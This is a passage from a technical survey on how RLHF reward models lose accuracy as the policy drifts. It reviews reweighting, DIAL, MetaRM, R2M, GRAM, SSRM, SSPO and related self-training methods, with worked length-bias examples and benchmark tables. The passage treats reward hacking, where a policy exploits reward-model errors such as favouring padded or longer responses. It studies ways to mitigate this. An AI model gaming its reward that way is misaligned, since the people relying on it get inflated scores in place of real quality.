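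A follow-up suggests that the weights matter even less. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained policies against a single fixed reward model and periodically updated only the KL reference. They used the same gold model and the same number of labeled summary pairs as before. Pythia 1B reached a win rate of 78.1%, compared with 62.2% under a fixed reference and 74.9% for the reweighting method after four retrainings. The comparison with reweighting isn't exact, since the newer runs used GRPO and a tuned penalty, and moving the reference took many more training steps. Moving the reference also raised Pythia 2.8B's win rate from 68.5% to 76.4%, but it didn't improve Qwen 2.5 1.5B's (82.5% and 82.0%).

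Resets helped more than a weaker penalty alone in both studies, even though the reward model stayed the same. The 2026 explanation is that long training between resets moves the policy to flatter regions, where small changes to the policy barely change the reward. Sharp peaks in a learned reward are likely to be errors if similar responses have similar true quality. In one run, the reward model's loss against gold labels on the policy's current outputs fell along with the sharpness. So a fixed reward model can become more accurate on the policy's outputs when the policy moves to where the model is already better.

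On a chatbot task with labels from GPT-4.1 nano, moving the reference beat an ordinary KL penalty for only one of three model sizes. Directly penalizing steep gradients did better than both at all three sizes. But the theory covers only errors that form sharp peaks, so it does not cover a reward that rises gently and steadily with length.

### Do large networks respond to weights at all?

Even full-strength weights might have little effect on a large reward model. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image and text classifiers with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but it faded over later passes through the data until differently weighted networks made much the same predictions.

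Weights help determine which errors a straight line makes when it can't fit every example, but they lose this role in a network flexible enough to fit all the training data. The logistic loss also weakens their effect. For a correctly ranked pair with a large lead $\Delta$, the loss is about $e^{-\Delta}$, so multiplying it by 256 has the same effect as reducing the lead by $\ln 256$, or about 5.5 points. As training continues, the leads grow without limit and a 5.5-point difference stops mattering. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of how the effect of weights fades.

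Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blame the loss function instead of the network's size. They propose a loss that falls more slowly, such as $1/\Delta$. With this loss, an example with a weight of 256 needs a lead 256 times as large to reach the same loss, so the weight's effect never becomes negligible. On image datasets, the new loss beat the weighted standard loss by up to 9 percentage points in accuracy. They also show that cubing the usual weight works well for a simplified linear model with unbalanced classes, whereas the exponent of 0.001 changes the weight in the opposite direction.

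It is unclear how much of this applies to reward models, partly because the fading takes time. Developers usually train the language model BERT for three or four passes on a new task, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiment the effect of extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, a 2026 paper, models this early phase, in which weights still matter. The reward models in the 2026 follow-up trained for a single pass, so they probably stopped early enough for the weights to have an effect. However, *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites evidence that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones. Apart from the follow-up, none of these studies tested reward models, and most weighted whole classes instead of individual inputs. They do not show that reweighting a reward model must fail, but they make it harder to believe that weights between 0.9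 and 1.0023 make a difference.

### When the old policy is unknown

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, apply a similar idea to direct preference optimization. Their training pairs came from many other models, including GPT-4, so they could not divide by the old policy's probability. Instead, they weight each pair by the current policy's probability of both responses. They average over tokens to keep long responses from getting tiny weights, and adjust for how confident the policy is at each point in the text.

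These are not importance weights, because they aren't divided by each response's probability under the old policy. Suppose response A's probability fell from 10% under the old policy to 5% under the new one, while response B's rose from 0.1% to 1%. The new policy produces A five times as often as B, but the old dataset contains A 100 times as often, so B should get 20 times A's weight. Weighting by the new probability alone gives A five times B's weight, so A ends up with 500 times B's influence instead of five times. Ackermann and colleagues show that this weighting is correct only if the old policy gave every response the same probability.

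Reweighting can still be a useful heuristic. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares responses with GPT-4's, reweighting raised the length-corrected win rate, averaged over five runs, from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for a Llama model. Most of the benefit came from weighting the rejected response. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that training on the policy's own outputs can work better. When Ackermann and colleagues reran the method, they described its improvement over direct preference optimization as consistent, but it had the higher win rate in only three of their six settings.

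Selecting pairs is a cruder alternative that needs no probabilities. In *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, Krishna and Sahoo (2024) had the current policy answer the prompts from about 75,000 old comparisons. They used an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to measure how similar in style each new answer was to the two old responses. They trained the reward model on the 2,000 most similar comparisons, trained the policy for a round, and selected again. The unlabeled answers therefore determined which old labels the reward model trained on. Selection may also avoid the fading problem, because Byrd and Lipton found that removing training examples had a lasting effect, while reducing their weights did not.

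The evidence comes from GPT-2 medium, a small, old model, with another language model as judge. Krishna and Sahoo tested four rules for selecting pairs. After two rounds, the resulting policies won 53% to 59% of comparisons against a policy whose reward model was trained on 2,000 random pairs. Against a policy whose reward model was trained on all 75,000 pairs, two of the rules won 55% and the other two won 41%. The rule that did best against the first policy was one of the two that won 41% against the second. Relevant pairs seem to be more useful than random ones, but it's unclear how to choose them, and Krishna and Sahoo did not measure the reward models' accuracy on new outputs.

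### When no old response resembles the new ones

In the original length example, the new policy averages 400 words. The support condition still holds in theory, but the old policy's probability of writing a response that long is about $10^{-23}$. Among 278,496 old pairs, the longest pair would average about 230 words per response.

Even such a pair has a raw weight of only about $10^{-16}$. The weighted estimate of risk is therefore practically zero for every reward model, including the one that ranks all the new pairs backwards. The estimator is still unbiased because, over endless repetitions, an extremely rare dataset with a pair of 400-word responses would get a weight large enough to make up for all the others.

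Rescaling the weights to average 1 doesn't help. Almost all of the weight then goes to the few longest pairs, and if preferences reverse at 250 words, people still chose the longer response in those pairs. The retrained line still slopes upward, and its loss on the new outputs remains high. Selecting the old comparisons most similar to the new outputs would pick the same pairs and lead to the same mistake.

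The raw weights are still useful as a warning, because they should average about 1 and here their average is far from that. Flattening hides this warning by pulling every weight toward 1. But like other measures of distance from the training data, the raw weights don't show whether the reward model is wrong.

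## Can a reward model adapt to new outputs without labelling them?

Ackermann and colleagues use reweighting, which changes how much each old label counts. It fails when no old response resembles the new ones. Other methods use the new outputs to change how the reward model represents responses or how far apart it scores them. In most of these methods, the old labels still determine which response is better.

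A reward model turns a prompt and response into a vector, called an embedding, and a final layer, the reward head, turns the embedding into a score. Many embeddings can fit the same old labels. In the length example, a reward model could fit them by counting words, or by checking whether a response answers the whole question without padding. The second rule also works for 400-word responses. If the new outputs could steer training toward such a rule, they would help even without labels.

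### Making old and new outputs indistinguishable

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, try to do this by removing whatever distinguishes old responses from new ones. Their method, DIAL, adds a second head to the reward model, called a critic. The critic $d$ assigns a number to each embedding $h$ and tries to make the average differ between old and new responses:

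$$W = \max_{d}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[d(h)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[d(h)].$$

A penalty limits how steep $d$ can be. $W$ then approximates the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the old embeddings to turn them into the new ones. The reward model minimizes

$$L_{\text{old}} + \lambda W,$$

where $L_{\text{old}}$ is the usual loss on the old comparisons and $\lambda$ is 0.01. At each step, the critic first gets better at telling the two sets apart. The embeddings then change to make this harder, while the reward head keeps fitting the old labels.

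In the length example, word count reveals which policy wrote a response, so DIAL discourages the reward model from using it. In a toy task that tests this idea, the reward model must pick which of five foods doesn't belong. If all its labeled examples have four desserts and one other food, it can succeed by learning to pick whatever isn't a dessert, which doesn't help with a list of vegetables. On new categories, accuracy averaged 32% with ordinary training and 56% with DIAL, compared with 20% for guessing.

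Wu and Choudhury also tested the reward model on four kinds of text for which it had few or no labels. The table gives accuracy for the first three and correlation with human scores for the fourth.

| Labeled texts → unlabeled texts | Old labels only | DIAL | Labels for the new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Reddit answers → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal rewrites of Reddit answers → originals | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
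| 10 safety comparisons → the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Fragments of student essays → whole essays | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

The Reddit tests suit the method because the new texts were versions of the same posts, so good answers were about as common in both sets, and the better answer stayed better. The essay test is closer to policy drift, because the texts changed from fragments of roughly 10 to 100 words to essays of 200 to 600. On that test, DIAL closed only 18% of the gap to a model trained on essay scores. Its rank correlation was 0.556, slightly below the 0.562 of a method that used no unlabeled essays.

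Wu and Choudhury tested a changing policy in one experiment, training a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO on 227 borderline questions. The model should answer some of these, such as how to kill a Python process, and refuse others. After each of 20 passes, they sampled one response per question and adapted the reward model to these responses. A larger language model checked whether the policy had answered or refused. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out questions. But they did not measure the reward model's accuracy on the policy's responses. The adapted reward model also received extra training on the old labels, and no run tested that training without the critic.

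### When matching removes the wrong thing

The critic penalizes any feature whose distribution has changed. If training is succeeding, quality is one of those features.

Suppose 50% of the old responses are good and 80% of the new ones are. If the embeddings of the two sets match perfectly, any classifier that uses them will label the same share of each set good. A classifier that makes no errors on the old responses will therefore label half of the new ones good, and be wrong on at least 30% of them. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) gives a general lower bound on this error. The bound is only a few percent in this example, but it holds for any method that matches the two sets perfectly and makes no errors on the old one. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes the effect on images of digits. Accuracy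 on the new images rose quickly, then fell while accuracy on the old ones was still improving. The fall was larger when the class shares differed more.

Comparisons are less vulnerable than good-or-bad labels. The reward model could match the two sets of scores by subtracting the same amount from every new score, which wouldn't change the ranking of new responses. Only comparisons between an old and a new response would become less accurate. If quality is normally distributed and training has raised it by one standard deviation, the model would wrongly favor the old response in 26% of such pairs. These errors may matter little in algorithms like GRPO, which compare the current policy's responses only with one another.

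A more serious problem is that matching the old and new distributions can rank new responses in the wrong order, even when quality hasn't changed. In the length example, old responses average 150 words and new ones 400, with the same spread. Subtracting 250 from each new length makes the two distributions identical, but so does replacing each new length with 550 minus that length. The first embedding scores a 425-word response above a 375-word one, and the second reverses that order. Both fit the old labels equally well, and the critic can't tell old responses from new ones under either, but only the second agrees with people's preferences. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs a similar counterexample. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge the problem in their food task, where DIAL could align fruits with vegetables and still learn the rule "not a fruit".

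They also prove a bound that seems to rule this out. If the reward changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance between responses, the error on new responses exceeds the error on old ones by at most $KW/2$, where $W$ is now the distance between the old and new responses themselves. But the proof doesn't account for changes in which response people prefer. Suppose people like 250 words best, an old pair has 199 and 300 words, and a new pair has 200 and 301. The preferred response changes from the longer to the shorter one. At 0.02 points per word, the linear reward model's error, measured as the probability it gives to the wrong response, rises from 12% to 88%, while the bound allows a rise of at most 1 percentage point.

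Matching can also discard information that people's preferences depend on. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) shows that losing this information adds an error that one can't observe without new labels. When the old and new distributions overlap, training on the old labels alone sometimes works better than matching.

### Spreading the scores apart

In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that, as PPO went on, their reward model gave more and more similar scores to different responses to the same prompt. They concluded that it was losing its ability to tell responses apart. But the scores could also have been right, since a policy may come to write responses of nearly equal quality.

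For $k$ new responses $s_1, \dots, s_k$ to a prompt, they measure the spread of the scores as

$$J(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j} \sigma\big(|r_\theta(x,s_i) - r_\theta(x,s_j)|\big).$$

Each training step then has two parts:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta').$$

The first step is a trial update that spreads out the scores of the new responses. The second step computes the gradient of the old loss at the trial parameters but applies it to the original parameters.

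Because $J$ uses an absolute value, the spread is the same whichever response scores higher, and the old labels alone determine the order. In the length example, that order is wrong for the new responses, so a larger spread only makes the reward model more confident in its mistakes. If it scores the wrong response 2 points higher instead of 1, the loss rises from 1.31 to 2.13.

It is also unclear whether the procedure increases the spread. Dou and colleagues say it learns more from old comparisons that also help separate the new responses, but a model whose score rises in a straight line with length would learn less from them. Suppose the slope is 1 point per 50 words and the trial step raises it to 1.5. For an old pair 50 words apart in which people chose the longer response, the gradient shrinks from 0.27 to 0.18, so the slope grows more slowly than in ordinary training. Large networks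 may behave differently. Dou and colleagues did find that score differences were more dispersed after using MetaRM, but they had rescaled the differences to run from 0 to 1, so we can't tell whether the original gaps grew.

In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, they alternated between retraining the reward model and training the policy. Human judges compared the trained policy with the starting one on 100 prompts per task. On summaries, the trained policy won 54% of comparisons after one round, 77% after four and 69% after five. On two dialogue tasks, its win rate peaked at 72% and 69% in the third round, then fell by 4 points on each. The reward on dialogue kept rising in the fourth round, so it could not be used to detect the decline.

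The best rounds also beat ordinary PPO, winning 54% to 67% of comparisons and losing 5% to 27%. But nobody compared them with several rounds of ordinary retraining on the same labels. The reward model's accuracy on old validation pairs stayed about the same. On new outputs, Dou and colleagues measured only the spread of its scores, not its accuracy.

### Keeping what two responses share

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, use the new outputs to teach the reward model which features to ignore. Besides a variant with synthetic preferences, they propose one based on multi-view learning, which treats two inputs as different views of the same thing and keeps what they have in common. Here the two views are two responses to one prompt. Small extra networks turn the reward model's last layer into representations $z_1$ and $z_2$, and training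 adds the loss

$$L_M = -I(z_1;z_2) + D_{\mathrm{SKL}}\big(p(z\mid v_1)\,\|\,p(z\mid v_2)\big).$$

The mutual information $I$ is high when one representation helps predict the other. $D_{\mathrm{SKL}}$, a symmetric form of the KL divergence, penalizes information that appears in only one representation. The total loss is the usual loss on old comparisons plus $0.5\,L_M$.

This makes sense for two photographs of a cat, because both should be labelled "cat". Two responses to one prompt share a topic, but one may be right and the other wrong, and a reward model has to detect that difference. If both received the same embedding, they would also receive the same score. Training on the old labels works against this, and the last layer can keep a difference that the extra networks discard. Still, $L_M$ doesn't distinguish superficial differences from important ones.

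Lang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO and sampled ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts. They then retrained the reward model with the new loss and trained the policy again from its starting point. The table shows how often each policy's responses beat those of an older OpenAI model.

| | PPO | Multi-view variant |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (805 prompts), model judge | 46.8% | 49.1% |
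| AlpacaFarm, human judges | 55.1% | 56.5% |
| LLMBar (100 prompts), model judge | 47.5% | 48.5% |
| Vicuna (80 prompts), model judge | 57.5% | 61.3% |

The gains are all in the same direction, but each is small enough to be due to chance. With a different loss, which trained the representation to keep as much information as possible about each response, the AlpacaFarm win rate fell to 44.4%, below PPO's. The multi-view variant's policy also beat PPO's on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but Lang and colleagues don't report whether the variant's reward model became more accurate.

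### Reading the policy's internal states

R2M, a method by Huang and colleagues, updates the reward model at every step of reinforcement learning. The reward model receives the text of each response and also the policy's last-layer hidden states, the vectors that the policy computes for each token. An attention layer extracts information from these states and mixes it into the reward model's embedding. The weight of this information grows during training, up to 30% or 40%.

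After each policy update, R2M takes the group of responses to a prompt and treats the highest-scored one as preferred over the lowest-scored one. The labels for this step therefore come from the reward model itself, with all the risks of self-training. Only the attention layer and the reward head change, which keeps the updates cheap. The loss is

$$0.7\,L_{\text{pair}} + 0.3\,H,$$

where $L_{\text{pair}}$ is the usual comparison loss on this pair. To compute $H$, R2M standardizes the group's scores, turns them into probabilities with a softmax, and takes the entropy. Huang and colleagues say that minimizing $H$ widens the gaps between scores. But standardizing divides out the size of the gaps, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 give the same $H$ as scores of 10, 20 and 30. The term instead favors groups in which one response stands out from the rest, whether or not it is the best one.

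The policies improved. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and raw win rates for a summarization policy. All runs used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with the others in its group.

| | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Updated reward head, no hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
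| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Hidden states therefore seem to add something that the self-made labels don't. On the dialogue task, replacing them with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%. But the hidden states may help for a reason unrelated to drift. The Llama policy had already been trained to follow instructions, and Huang and colleagues found that its deeper layers partly separate preferred from rejected responses. R2M might work mainly because it uses information from a second model. A run with hidden states from the frozen starting policy would help distinguish the two explanations.

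The reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another, but Huang and colleagues measured it on 1,024 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, not on the policy's latest outputs. Their theory doesn't show that R2M is more accurate on those outputs either. The upper bound on error is lower for R2M than for an ordinary reward model, but the term for policy drift is the same in both bounds.

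### Pretraining on unlabeled pairs

Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, use unlabeled responses before any preference labels. GRAM is a language model that reads a prompt and two responses and predicts which response is better. In the first stage, it learns to write both responses, given only the prompt, by minimizing

$$-\log \pi(y_a, y_b \mid x).$$

The aim is to learn how responses to the same prompt differ. In the second stage, GRAM learns from labeled comparisons with the loss

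$$-\log\sigma(\Delta) + \epsilon\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the preferred response's lead and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The second term discourages overconfidence. The loss on a pair is lowest at a lead of 2.2 points, or 90% confidence.

With an 8-billion-parameter model and 400,000 unlabeled pairs, GRAM reached 85.1% accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that differs from its training data. The same kind of model reached 80.7% without the first stage, and the plain version reached 80.0%, so most of GRAM's gain over the plain version came from the unlabeled pairs.

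Another experiment tested whether unlabeled texts help more when they resemble the ones to be judged. All the models learned from 5,000 labeled comparisons of summaries, but their pretraining differed.

| Pretraining | Accuracy on summaries |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5% |
| 100,000 general pairs without summaries | 67.4% |
| 100,000 general pairs including summaries | 71.6% |
| 100,000 pairs of summaries | 74.7% |

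This is direct evidence that unlabeled outputs of the right kind can make a reward model more accurate on such outputs. But the labels were also for summaries. Policy drift is a harder problem, because the unlabeled outputs would come from the new policy and the labels from the old one.

GRAM also performed better during reinforcement learning. The gold score kept rising during PPO training with GRAM, but began to fall early with the other reward models. The policy trained with GRAM won 12.6% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 8.8% for the best alternative. Wang, Gan and colleagues pretrained GRAM once and did not update it as the policy changed, so these results show that it withstood some policy drift, not that it adapted.

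*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also pretrains on unlabeled responses, but it keeps the information that DIAL removes. Its reward model learns to tell whether two responses come from the same policy, then rewards responses that resemble those of a desired policy. In its own version of the two-worlds argument, the paper argues that any criterion for ranking responses often has an opposite that reverses the ranking. Rewarding resemblance avoids this problem only if someone has already chosen which policy to imitate.

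In the length example, pretraining on the new policy's responses could teach a reward model to recognize padding. But the old responses contained little padding, so their labels would not show how much people dislike it.

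## What happens when the reward model labels the new outputs itself?

A reward model can compare the new policy's responses itself, and developers can then retrain it on the resulting "pseudo-labels" as if they were human labels. The model that assigns pseudo-labels is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. In self-training, both are versions of the same model.

A reward model can learn from its own pseudo-labels because labels based on one feature can train it to reward another. Suppose a reward model recognizes whether a response answers the whole question but has never seen responses that cite sources. If the new policy's complete answers also tend to cite sources, most pseudo-labels will favor responses with citations, and the student will learn to reward citations too. This helps if citations correlate with quality. But in the length example, the longest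 responses might also have the most headings, and the student would then learn to reward headings only because the teacher wrongly favors length.

### Labeling, filtering and retraining

*Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a reward model trained on a small set of human comparisons. In each round of the paper's method, SSRM, the model labels every unlabeled pair. SSRM keeps the labels with at least 80% confidence and continues training the model on these and all the human labels. In the next round, the updated model labels all the unlabeled pairs again.

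For two of their three models, He and colleagues took about 700,000 comparisons from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. The third model, PairRM, was already a reward model, so they gave it only unlabeled pairs from another dataset. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| | Human labels used | Before self-training | After three rounds | Trained on all human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
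| Gemma 2B | 175,000 | 52.4% | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8% | 84.2% | 86.2% |
| PairRM 0.4B | none | 58.0% | 70.1% | not tested |

Self-training closed 76% of the gap to full labeling for Gemma and 88% for Llama. A small policy trained on the self-trained Gemma's labels scored 2.29 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4, compared with 1.76 when the labels came from the earlier Gemma model. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that repeated self-training can match or surpass training on all the human labels.

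The unlabeled pairs in SSRM came from a fixed set, which for Gemma and Llama was drawn from the same datasets as the labeled pairs. The results therefore show that self-training can reduce the need for human labels, but not that it can keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes. Each round also trained on the human-labeled pairs again, and the comparison in the table doesn't separate the effect of this extra training from that of the pseudo-labels.

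An earlier method for simulated robots did use a policy that changed during training. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) trained a reward model on comparisons of short clips of a robot's behavior. A program that had access to the true reward made these comparisons in place of human judges. The unlabeled clips came from the robot's own experience during training, and SURF kept only pseudo-labels with more than 99% or 99.9% confidence, depending on the task. On one robot-arm task, the policy reached a success rate of about 100% after a few hundred comparisons, while the same algorithm without SURF reached about 50%. But the program also kept comparing new clips as the policy changed, so SURF did not rely on old labels alone.

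### Why mistakes grow

Let $\Delta$ be the first response's lead in score and $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ the reward model's probability that this response is better. If the training label gives this a probability of $q$, the loss and its gradient are

$$\ell = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\Delta} = p - q.$$

A soft pseudo-label is the model's own probability, so $q = p$, the gradient is zero, and training on the label changes nothing. A hard pseudo-label rounds the probability to 0 or 1. If $p$ is above one half, the gradient is $p - 1$, which is negative, so training increases the lead. If $p$ is below one half, training makes the lead more negative. In both cases, the model becomes more confident in its prediction, whether or not the prediction is right.

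In the length example, the reward model scores the 425-word response 1 point above the 375-word one, which gives it a 73% probability of being better. A hard pseudo-label favors the longer response and increases its lead, with a gradient of size 0.27. A human label would favor the shorter response and reduce the lead, with a gradient of size 0.73. If further rounds of pseudo-labeling raise the lead to 3 points, the loss on the human label rises from 1.31 to 3.05. This strengthening of a model's errors by training on its own predictions is called confirmation bias.

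In 2019, Arazo and colleagues showed that image classifiers trained on their own labels without precautions overfitted to the wrong ones. Including a minimum number of human-labeled images in every training batch helped, as did training on blends of two images and their labels.

Some reward model results fit the same pattern. RewardBench has a category of difficult chat questions on which, according to He and colleagues, a preference for longer responses hurts accuracy. During self-training, PairRM's accuracy in this category fell from 53% to 43%, although its overall accuracy rose by 12 points. A self-reinforcing bias toward long responses would have this effect, but He and colleagues did not test that explanation. Llama's accuracy in the same category also moved the other way, rising from 41% to 59%.

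A newer paper, *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), directly tested the simplest kind of self-labeling on outputs from a changing policy. The reward model scored 16 responses to each prompt, then was trained to prefer the one it scored highest over the one it scored lowest. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks started at 76.0% and ended at 76.0% with one policy and 76.1% with another. R2M, the method that reads the policy's hidden states, creates its labels the same way. When R2M didn't use the hidden states, those labels lowered its win rate on summaries.

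In one example of what can go wrong, the task was to name the topic of a passage about early color film. The reward model gave its highest score to "Color motion-picture photography" (7.719) and its lowest to "Color cinematography" (7.469). Both answers are correct, but a hard label still trains the reward model to widen the gap between their scores, which it can do only by favoring one wording over the other.

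### Drift makes confident labels less accurate

A confidence threshold protects against wrong labels only if confidence matches accuracy. Suppose 4,000 pairs pass a threshold of 95%. If the model is right on 95% of them, 200 labels are wrong, but if its accuracy on these new outputs is only 75%, 1,000 are wrong. A reward model can tolerate this many errors fairly well if they are random, as in the test with randomized labels described earlier. Errors caused by drift are more harmful because they tend to follow a pattern, which the student can learn.

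In the length example, a confidence threshold can even select only wrong labels. At 0.02 points per word, the reward model reaches 80% confidence when two responses differ by 69 words. About 5% of pairs from the 400-word policy differ by at least that much, and in all of them the reward model scores the longer response higher while people prefer the shorter one.

Suppose training on these labels raises the slope from 0.02 to 0.03 points per word. The model then needs a length difference of 46 words to reach 80% confidence, and 19% of pairs pass instead of 5%. The number of confident labels can therefore grow without the labels getting better. In SSRM's experiment with Gemma, it grew from 135,000 in the first round to 231,000 in the second. He et al. attribute this to the model's growing confidence, and in their experiment accuracy rose too.

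The policy then trains on the new scores. With the weak penalty used earlier ($\beta = 0.05$), the steeper slope moves the best average length from 400 words to 525. The next round of unlabeled outputs comes from this policy, so the reward model labels responses that are even further from anything people have judged. With a fixed set of unlabeled pairs, the reward model's errors can grow, but they can't change which pairs it labels next.

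### Defenses against confirmation bias

A stricter threshold reduces the number of wrong labels if accuracy rises with confidence. But it also reduces what the model can learn from each pair, because the gradient from a hard label has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's confidence in that label. This is 0.2 at 80% confidence and 0.001 at 99.9%. SURF addresses this by labeling the full clips and then training on randomly cropped versions of them. The model may be less certain about the cropped clips, so the gradient can be larger.

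Recalibration lowers the reward model's confidence to match its accuracy. If people checked 100 of the 4,000 confident pairs, they would agree with the model on about 75. After rescaling, the model's confidence on such pairs would be close to 75%, and the pairs would no longer pass the threshold. This takes few human labels, but they must be on the new outputs, because checking old outputs would not reveal the problem. SSRM improved Gemma's calibration, but He and colleagues measured this on data from the same datasets, without drift.

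Soft labels have an effect if they come from a different model (the teacher), such as a frozen earlier version. The gradient is then the student's probability minus the teacher's, so training stops changing the student once it is as confident as the teacher. In the length example, this would keep the loss at 1.31 instead of letting it rise to 3.05, but it wouldn't correct the existing error.

A separate teacher can correct the student's errors if it doesn't share them, but reward models trained on the same comparisons often share errors. A slowly updated teacher, whose parameters are a running average of the student's, mainly delays the feedback. If each update moves the teacher 1% of the way toward the student, its original parameters have a weight of 37% after 100 updates. The other 63% comes from versions of the student that learned from the teacher's labels.

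Debiased self-training, which Chen and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2022, uses two output layers on the same network. One learns only from human labels and assigns the pseudo-labels, and the other learns from the pseudo-labels. A wrong pseudo-label therefore can't directly change the layer that produced it, although it can still change the features that both layers use.

SSRM keeps all the human labels in the training set, which stops the pseudo-labels from overriding what people said about the old responses. This doesn't help when the human labels are consistent with the errors in the pseudo-labels. In the length example, people preferred the longer of two old responses, so the retained labels also push the slope upward.

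### Labeling single responses

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, pseudo-label single responses instead of pairs. Their method, SSPO, trains a policy without a separate reward model. It scores each response by the average log-probability that the policy gives its tokens, multiplied by a constant. SSPO estimates how these scores are distributed among the winners and the losers of the human comparisons, then chooses the threshold that puts the fewest scores on the wrong side. Unlabeled responses above the threshold count as winners, and the others as losers.

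Drift can cause more errors with such a threshold than with comparisons. Suppose the scores of winners and losers are normally distributed around 1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is 0, and 16% of losers score above it. If new responses of the same quality all score 1.5 points higher, 69% of the bad ones count as winners. The shift would not change the result of comparing two new responses. SSPO updates its threshold during training, but it uses the labeled pairs to do this.

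Lee and colleagues did not test this case, because their unlabeled responses came from fixed datasets. In the main experiment, they used up to 6,113 human comparisons and 20,786 responses from UltraChat, a dataset for supervised fine-tuning. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| | Mistral 7B, 611 comparisons | Mistral 7B, 6,113 comparisons | Llama 3 8B, 611 comparisons | Llama 3 8B, 6,113 comparisons |
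|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRM | 14.9% | 16.2% | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| Best other method | 18.2% | 19.1% | 14.4% | 16.7% |
| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% | 14.8% | 20.7% |

The large gains for Mistral don't necessarily mean that the pseudo-labels were accurate. When SSPO counts a response as a winner, it trains the policy to make that response more likely, much as supervised fine-tuning does. The policy may improve just by imitating well-written responses. In one of the paper's examples, SSPO's answer to a question about sewing on a button adopts the step-by-step format of a similar UltraChat response.

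A toy experiment also suggests that some of the gain comes from another source. The model had to prefer the shortest word in a prompt over the longest. Lee and colleagues swapped half of the labels, so the comparisons no longer indicated which word to prefer. SSPO still reached 75.7% accuracy with 10 comparisons, and 56.3% with 100. Perhaps the model already assigned short words a higher probability, and self-training strengthened this tendency, which happened to be correct.

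To limit confirmation bias, SSPO trains almost entirely on the human comparisons at first, then gradually gives the pseudo-labels more weight. With 611 comparisons, the weight on human data can fall to about 3%. Lee and colleagues call this schedule crucial, but using a constant weight of 50% instead lowered Mistral's win rate by only 0.7 points. They also show that the scores of winners and losers move apart during training, but this would be expected from fitting the human comparisons and doesn't show whether the pseudo-labels on UltraChat were right.

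### Adding reasons to the labels

A reward model can also write out its reasoning before it chooses a response. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2025) teach this through self-training, using a second model that writes an argument for a given label on a pair of responses. They trained the second model on 40,500 comparisons for which people had written reasons. They first had it write arguments for a million existing comparisons, then trained the reward model on the results.

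Three rounds of self-training followed, each with 500,000 new examples from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The reward model labeled each pair several times and kept the majority label. Labels with low confidence were discarded, then the second model wrote the arguments, and simple rules removed malformed ones. Finally, the reward model trained on the comparisons with human-written reasons.

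| | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, scores only | 76.0% | 74.4% |
| 8B, chooses a response without reasoning | 79.2% | 76.9% |
| 8B, GRAM-R² | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| 3B, chooses a response without reasoning | 77.1% | 76.6% |
| 3B, GRAM-R² | 83.8% | 80.3% |

These gains combine the effects of reasoning, human-written explanations and pseudo-labels. Wang, Mu and colleagues found that accuracy on RM-Bench generally rose with the amount of pretraining data. Most of the gain came from the first 1.5 million examples, which included human-labeled ones, and the final 1 million added less.

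The defenses target random mistakes. A majority vote helps if the reward model answers inconsistently, but not if it makes the same mistake every time. The second model doesn't check the label either, since its task is to argue for whatever label it receives. If the reward model prefers a padded response, the second model may praise its thoroughness, and the student then learns both the mistake and a justification for it. The study used a fixed set of unlabeled data, so it doesn't show how often this would happen as the policy changes.

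### Grading responses against an expected score

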